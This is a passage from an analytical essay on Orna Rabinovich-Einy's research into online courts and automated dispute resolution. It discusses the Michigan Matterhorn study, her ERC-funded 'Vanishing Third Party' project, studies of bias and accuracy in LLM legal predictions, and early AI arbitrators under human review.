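Rabinovich-Einy told Hayadan that each combination of procedure and medium reflects different values, and so leads to different experiences and results for different people. She and Rabeea Assy wrote an article on a related theme, *Is the Process the Message?*, whose title adapts the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message".

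Other researchers have found reasons for caution about remote hearings. *Digital Inequalities and Access to Justice* (2023) points out that enthusiasts had praised virtual courts for decades while little research examined their effect on poor people without lawyers. *How hearing mediums impact family law cases*, published by the National Center for State Courts, covers a Utah study of people who represented themselves in family cases. It reports that remote hearings needed more attention to fairness and engagement, and that people wanted to choose between attending in person or remotely. In *Online courts*, Mentovich and Rabinovich-Einy discuss criminal cases, where the stakes are higher than a traffic fine and there are risks to a defendant's rights to be present, to have a lawyer and to confront witnesses.

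### The 2019 forecast

In October 2019, before the Michigan study came out, Rabinovich-Einy told Dori that about 75% of all lawsuits would be online within a decade. She argued that people should stop romanticising human justice, which includes unexplained rulings, plea bargains with dangerous criminals and unjust compromises. Her point is fair but limited. Few drivers with a ticket get a patient hearing from a judge, so it makes little sense to compare an online court with an ideal trial.

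She also conceded that online courts may disadvantage people who write badly, that differences in education and digital skill remain even when everyone has a smartphone, and that a judge who never meets a defendant may feel less compassion. She repeated her earlier warning about programmers' prejudices and added that an algorithm may lack nuance and empathy. Mentovich and colleagues made a similar point about mercy, writing that hiding who people are can also hide good reasons to treat them differently. They suggested that a platform could let people disclose such facts when justice requires it. They also worried that judges who relied on a screen to prevent bias might stop looking for it in themselves.

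Matterhorn did not replace the judge, so the Michigan findings support only changing what a judge sees and asks. Dori goes much further, presenting them as evidence that replacing lawyers, mediators and judges with technology reduces the effect of stereotypes.

The forecast has until October 2029 to come true, and whether it does will depend on what counts as online. The pandemic brought many courts much closer to 75% if a single video hearing is enough, but the target is much harder to reach if the whole case has to run on a platform like Matterhorn. In the Michigan sample, about 58% of the cases that closed after the launch went through Matterhorn. Many drivers still went in person, even though these were simple cases and going online saved a trip to court. Most lawsuits are harder to settle with a form, so just letting people choose to go online seems unlikely to bring the figure to 75%.

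Rabinovich-Einy's model in the interview is British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which people must use for the kinds of dispute it covers. By 2019 these also included injury claims of up to C$50,000. The tribunal tries to make this fair by using language that an eleven- or twelve-year-old could understand. Staff help inexperienced users by telephone, and the adjudicator can hear a case online, by phone or in person.

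Requiring people to use online courts would also address a problem found in the Michigan study, where black drivers seemed to gain most from Matterhorn but were less likely than others to use it. Mentovich and colleagues thought compulsory online courts were unlikely to become established in the United States soon. They recommended instead that courts actively encourage the groups who do worst in courtrooms to try the online procedure.

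## When algorithms replace judges and mediators

Matterhorn left every decision to a human judge. Rabinovich-Einy now studies what happens when software takes over that work as well, and she calls this dispute resolution automation (DRA). The term is broad. It covers programs that issue judgments, but also those that tell a tenant whether she has a claim, suggest wording for her offer to the landlord or predict what a court would award her.

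### The vanishing third party

Rabinovich-Einy (2025) makes her argument in *The Vanishing Third Party*, an article in Hebrew. The title echoes "the vanishing trial", Galanter's phrase for how few cases now reach a full trial.

Rabinovich-Einy starts from the claim that our ideas of justice assume a human third party. She draws on Martin Shapiro, who studied courts across history and observed that two people in a quarrel everywhere turn to a third instead of fighting. At first both sides chose this person, who might be a village elder. Later it was a judge, whose authority came from the law and from public office. A good judge or mediator helps people past barriers, treats both sides with respect and guards against an unjust result, so all three of her measures of justice depend on that person. The safeguards also depend on a person being in that role, since legal systems control who may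 serve as a judge and let other people review the decisions.

The argument also depends on algorithms taking over this role, and the evidence that they are is mixed. The step-by-step design that eBay pioneered and British Columbia's tribunal adopted can settle most disputes before a human third party gets involved, but it does so without AI. Insurers and lawyers increasingly negotiate based on a program's forecast of what a court would decide. American courts have set bail using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A human still makes the bail decision, but a judge who always follows the score is in effect letting the program decide. Rabinovich-Einy argues that the line between recommending, predicting and deciding is blurred.

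She concedes that algorithms settle few disputes on their own so far, mostly where the parties are bargaining over money. But CORDIS's project summary, *Smart computers as judges*, calls automation "certain to expand dramatically". The claim that the third party is disappearing is therefore partly a forecast.

Rabinovich-Einy concludes from these two claims that the law needs new concepts and new rules. The case for new rules is stronger. A rule that stops judges from hearing their relatives' cases has no obvious meaning for a program, and the duty to give reasons is hard to apply to a system whose programmers may be unable to explain a result. The need for new concepts is less clear. She defines procedural justice by what the parties perceive, and researchers can ask people whether a program treated them fairly, as Mentovich and colleagues asked the users of Matterhorn. That measure would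 still be useful even if software scored badly on it.

### Dividing a house and deciding a claim

Amica, an Australian government service that offers separating couples AI-supported negotiation, is one of Rabinovich-Einy's few examples of automated bargaining already in use. If a program of this kind suggests that the wife should keep 60% of the value of the house, the couple can refuse. The software does part of a mediator's job but none of a judge's, because any settlement still requires the couple's consent.

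Algorithms clearly improve access to justice, because a couple who cannot afford a mediator at least get a starting point. It is harder to measure what is lost without a mediator, who might notice that the husband answers every question for his wife, or that she would give up the house just to end the conversation. A program that has only their typed answers could easily miss both.

The suggested figure may also be less neutral than it looks. Rabinovich-Einy points out that such predictions rely mostly on published rulings, because private settlements are confidential. A program trained on rulings would base its figure on what judges awarded couples whose cases went to judgment, and these couples may differ from those who want to settle. Confidentiality, which she examined in 2002 as a threat to public scrutiny, here keeps the most relevant examples out of the training data.

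If an AI decides a builder's claim for an unpaid bill, the losing side cannot refuse the result, so it needs reasons and a way to challenge them. Rabinovich-Einy argues that a procedure will struggle to earn legitimacy if nobody can tell which principles produced the outcome. A program used across a country can also repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a prejudiced judge harms the people in one courtroom. The people hurt by such a mistake may be poor or recent immigrants, who often lack the means to contest a decision.

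Automation is therefore most advanced where the parties' consent gives them some protection, and still rare where replacing the human would matter most. An experiment by Sela, which Rabinovich-Einy cites, points to a similar divide. Participants rated mediation as fairer when an algorithm ran it, but they thought a human was fairer when the third party decided the case. A single theory of automation may not fit both situations well. Rabinovich-Einy partly allows for this by insisting that researchers study each procedure in its own context and by expecting the effects to vary between groups.

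### The European grant

The European Research Council chose the project under its 2021 call for proposals. According to the University of Haifa, Rabinovich-Einy was one of 13 Israeli scientists to receive this type of grant that year. Alongside the project's theoretical work, she plans to write model rules for courts that adopt automation and to develop new ways of evaluating automated procedures. The DRA Lab warns that without a theory, the motives of private platforms and court administrators' wish to reduce their caseloads will shape automation. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh had already described how the wish to reduce caseloads spoiled mediation in the courts.

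The University of Haifa's *European Research Council (ERC) Research Project Call for Applications 2023-2024* describes a five-year study of four online platforms that handle real cases, one each in France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel. The platforms are automated to different degrees. The researchers planned to combine the platforms' case records with surveys and interviews, and to use computers to analyse the messages people write during negotiations and mediations. They also planned experiments on dispute resolution platforms. The university announced the award in 2022, so the project should run until at least 2027.

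The comparison covers one platform in each country, so if French users feel less fairly treated than Dutch users, the cause could be the software, the law, the type of dispute or the people who use the platform. Experiments can isolate the effect of the software by randomly assigning people to a human or a program, but the participants have little at stake. Rabinovich-Einy acknowledges that random assignment is difficult in real cases. She also expects trouble getting data, because private companies run many of the platforms and public bodies often have no policy for collecting it.

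The lab has so far published more theory and reviews than results from the four platforms. CORDIS's *The 'Vanishing Third Party'* lists one publication from the grant, the Hebrew article. The DRA Lab's own list is longer and includes the 2025 article on prevention, the study of Israeli tribunals and two works on AI in international courts, which is the field of the lab's researcher Vera Shikhelman. It does not include a comparison of the four platforms.

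Some of the empirical work has been presented at conferences. DRA Lab's *Conferences* lists an April 2025 talk in London on public acceptance of AI in courts. The research used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, so researchers can work out which features matter most to them. Another talk, at Cornell Tech in New York in March 2026, covered a large computer analysis of how human facilitators behave in divorce negotiations. Such work could matter a great deal to the project, because judging what software loses requires knowing what human facilitators do.

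Rabinovich-Einy also co-wrote *Process Pluralism, AI and Legitimacy* with Schwartz-Maor, Shikhelman and Mentovich. The University of Haifa lists it as forthcoming in the *Ohio State Journal on Dispute Resolution*. It is a scoping review, which maps existing research on a question and identifies gaps. It covers studies of how AI affects trust and legitimacy in courts and informal procedures. Such a review can show that people accept AI in some settings and reject it in others, but it usually cannot reliably measure the size of the difference.

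### Accuracy and empathy

*The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, a chapter by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy in a 2026 Cambridge handbook on AI and civil disputes, discusses part of the same literature. It distinguishes AI's older strengths, such as speed, accuracy and consistency, from "soft skills" such as empathy and creativity, which most people until recently thought only humans had. Earlier legal AI mainly handled large numbers of simple cases. Large language models (LLMs) can also reword an angry message or acknowledge that someone is upset, which brings them closer to a mediator's work.

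Many of the studies they review find that people prefer a human decision-maker, though this depends on the task. In a divorce, for instance, people may accept an algorithm more readily for dividing money than for emotional questions. People also tend to be more favourable to AI early in a case than later. Those who prefer algorithms usually mention consistency, accuracy and impartiality. In a 2020 study of technology and Chinese justice by Benjamin Minhao Chen and Zhiyu Li, 87.7% of respondents thought machine learning would make legal outcomes more certain, including some who would still rather have a human judge.

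A 2022 experiment by Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia fits the division less well. In the main text of the chapter, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite it as evidence that people value algorithms for their accuracy, but their footnote reports almost the opposite. Participants thought a decision by an algorithm was less fair than one by a human. Their views of its accuracy accounted for 29% of the difference, and the chance to tell their side of the story for only 2%. Rabinovich-Einy's Hebrew article also describes the experiment as showing a preference for humans.

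The difference matters because accuracy is supposed to be AI judges' strong point. If people distrust them mainly because they expect mistakes, a good record could persuade people to trust them even if they showed no empathy. In the experiment, letting people present their case to the algorithm also offset some of human judges' advantage, so courts could narrow the gap through the way they design the process.

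The most striking evidence on soft skills comes from Jinzhe Tan and colleagues, who compared an LLM with human mediators in 2024. Evaluators rated the LLM's choice of how to intervene as good as or better than the human's in 62% of cases, and the wording of its messages as good or better in 84%. Both figures include ties, so they do not show how often the LLM was better. The evaluators were also not expert mediators, as Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy note, and they mainly judged whether the messages were clear and had the right tone. A polite message can still be a mistake, for example if it pushes a frightened spouse to compromise.

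Another study in the chapter suggests that some of the distrust comes from knowing that a machine is involved. People were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know who had written it. Once they knew, they relied more on the lawyers, according to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy. This could be prejudice against machines or a sensible preference for an adviser who can be held responsible for mistakes.

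Much of this research is old. Many studies of public attitudes came out before the best-known LLMs and described the AI to participants only vaguely. The tests of legal skill used models such as GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 averaged about 77 out of 100 on one set of legal reasoning tasks. Far stronger models have since replaced all four, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The mediation study probably understates current abilities too.

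Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy are less convincing when they suggest that hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make with confidence, may be worth accepting for the sake of creativity. This makes some sense when a mediator is looking for a new way for a couple to share a holiday home, since the couple can reject a bad idea, but none when a judge needs to know whether a precedent exists.

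At the end of the chapter they ask whether society should hand these roles over to AI completely, even if it performs as well as people do. They worry less about the results than about what it would mean to go through a legal dispute without ever dealing with a human third party. They leave the question open. Human contact seems most valuable when someone could lose their liberty or their children, because that person may want somebody to answer for the decision. Requiring it is harder to justify for a couple who would rather type than sit in a room with a mediator. It also costs money, and a court that promised everyone a human without hiring more people would make them wait longer.

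### Race, gender and predicted convictions

The DRA Lab's study of bias in LLMs concerns criminal cases, where mistakes are most serious. It examines how race, gender and priming (exposing a model to an idea before asking the question) affect the models' predictions of whether a defendant will be convicted. The lab lists a presentation at a computer science and law conference in Berkeley in March 2026, and an earlier version in Chicago in May 2025 under the title *Algorithmic Fairness at All Costs?* The lab lists the study without saying who wrote it, so it cannot be counted among Rabinovich-Einy's own publications.

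Bias in a prediction is harder to interpret than bias in a verdict. If courts convict black defendants more often than others on the same evidence, an accurate model will predict more convictions for them. That prediction helps a defence lawyer assess a client's risk, but it is dangerous if a judge treats it as advice, because the court then repeats its past bias.

Another team found signs of this conflict between accuracy and fairness. *LLMs on Trial* tested 16 models on a set of 177,100 case facts, changing details such as the characteristics of the people involved. It found widespread inconsistency, bias, and errors that affected some groups more than others. The models that predicted outcomes more accurately were also more biased. Newer and larger models were no fairer, so courts cannot count on the next version to solve the problem.

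### How soon to adopt AI

Some scholars reject AI judges on principle. Rabinovich-Einy treats the American law professor Frank Pasquale as a leading sceptic, who argued for limits on legal automation in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019). Sceptics object, among other things, that finding patterns across past cases is very different from reasoning about the case at hand. LLMs have weakened this objection because they can write out reasons for a decision. But those reasons may not be what produced the model's answer, and a model cannot be held responsible for them as a judge can. The point about responsibility is stronger, since human judges sometimes rationalise too.

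Jack Kieffaber, Kimo Gandall and Kenny McLaren would move much faster. They built an AI arbitrator called Judge.ai and reported in January 2025 that it produced no hallucinations and no incomplete answers. They were promoting their own product, as their paper's title, *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, makes clear. An arbitrator can also decide a case wrongly while citing only real cases.

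*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that, in criminal sentencing, every LLM it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper presents this as a sign that LLMs, with the right instructions, can sentence more accurately than people. The result is good evidence of consistency, which matters to a defendant who might otherwise draw an unusually harsh judge, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy. If the judges as a group are too severe, so is their average. A program that always gave a typical sentence would also do well on this test, while ignoring what was special about each case.

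Rabinovich-Einy thinks automation could ease the delays and costs that keep people out of court, but she wants evidence and rules before it spreads. Early adopters can reply that waiting also does harm, because many people now get no hearing at all. The time her own paper took to publish gives them some support. The journal accepted *The Vanishing Third Party* in June 2024 and published it in May 2025, and LLMs improved a great deal in the meantime. Research on one model may be out of date before a court can act on it. She could reply that rules about giving reasons, appeals and access to data do not depend on which model a court buys.

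When Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy wrote their chapter in 2024 and early 2025, most courts avoided letting AI decide cases and were still trying out tools for research, translation, summaries and case management. Individual judges sometimes used AI on their own initiative. In 2024, a judge on an American federal appeals court disclosed that he had used ChatGPT to help him with a case. That October, Delaware allowed its judges and their clerks to use generative AI.

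Arbitration can change faster because the parties choose the procedure. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center published guidelines on AI in April 2024. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each award.

The 2026 guidance from the NCTDR and ICODR likewise relies on human oversight. The protection this gives will depend on whether the reviewer has the time and confidence to disagree. An arbitrator who approves fifty drafts in an afternoon is mostly signing them instead of checking the evidence and deciding each case.
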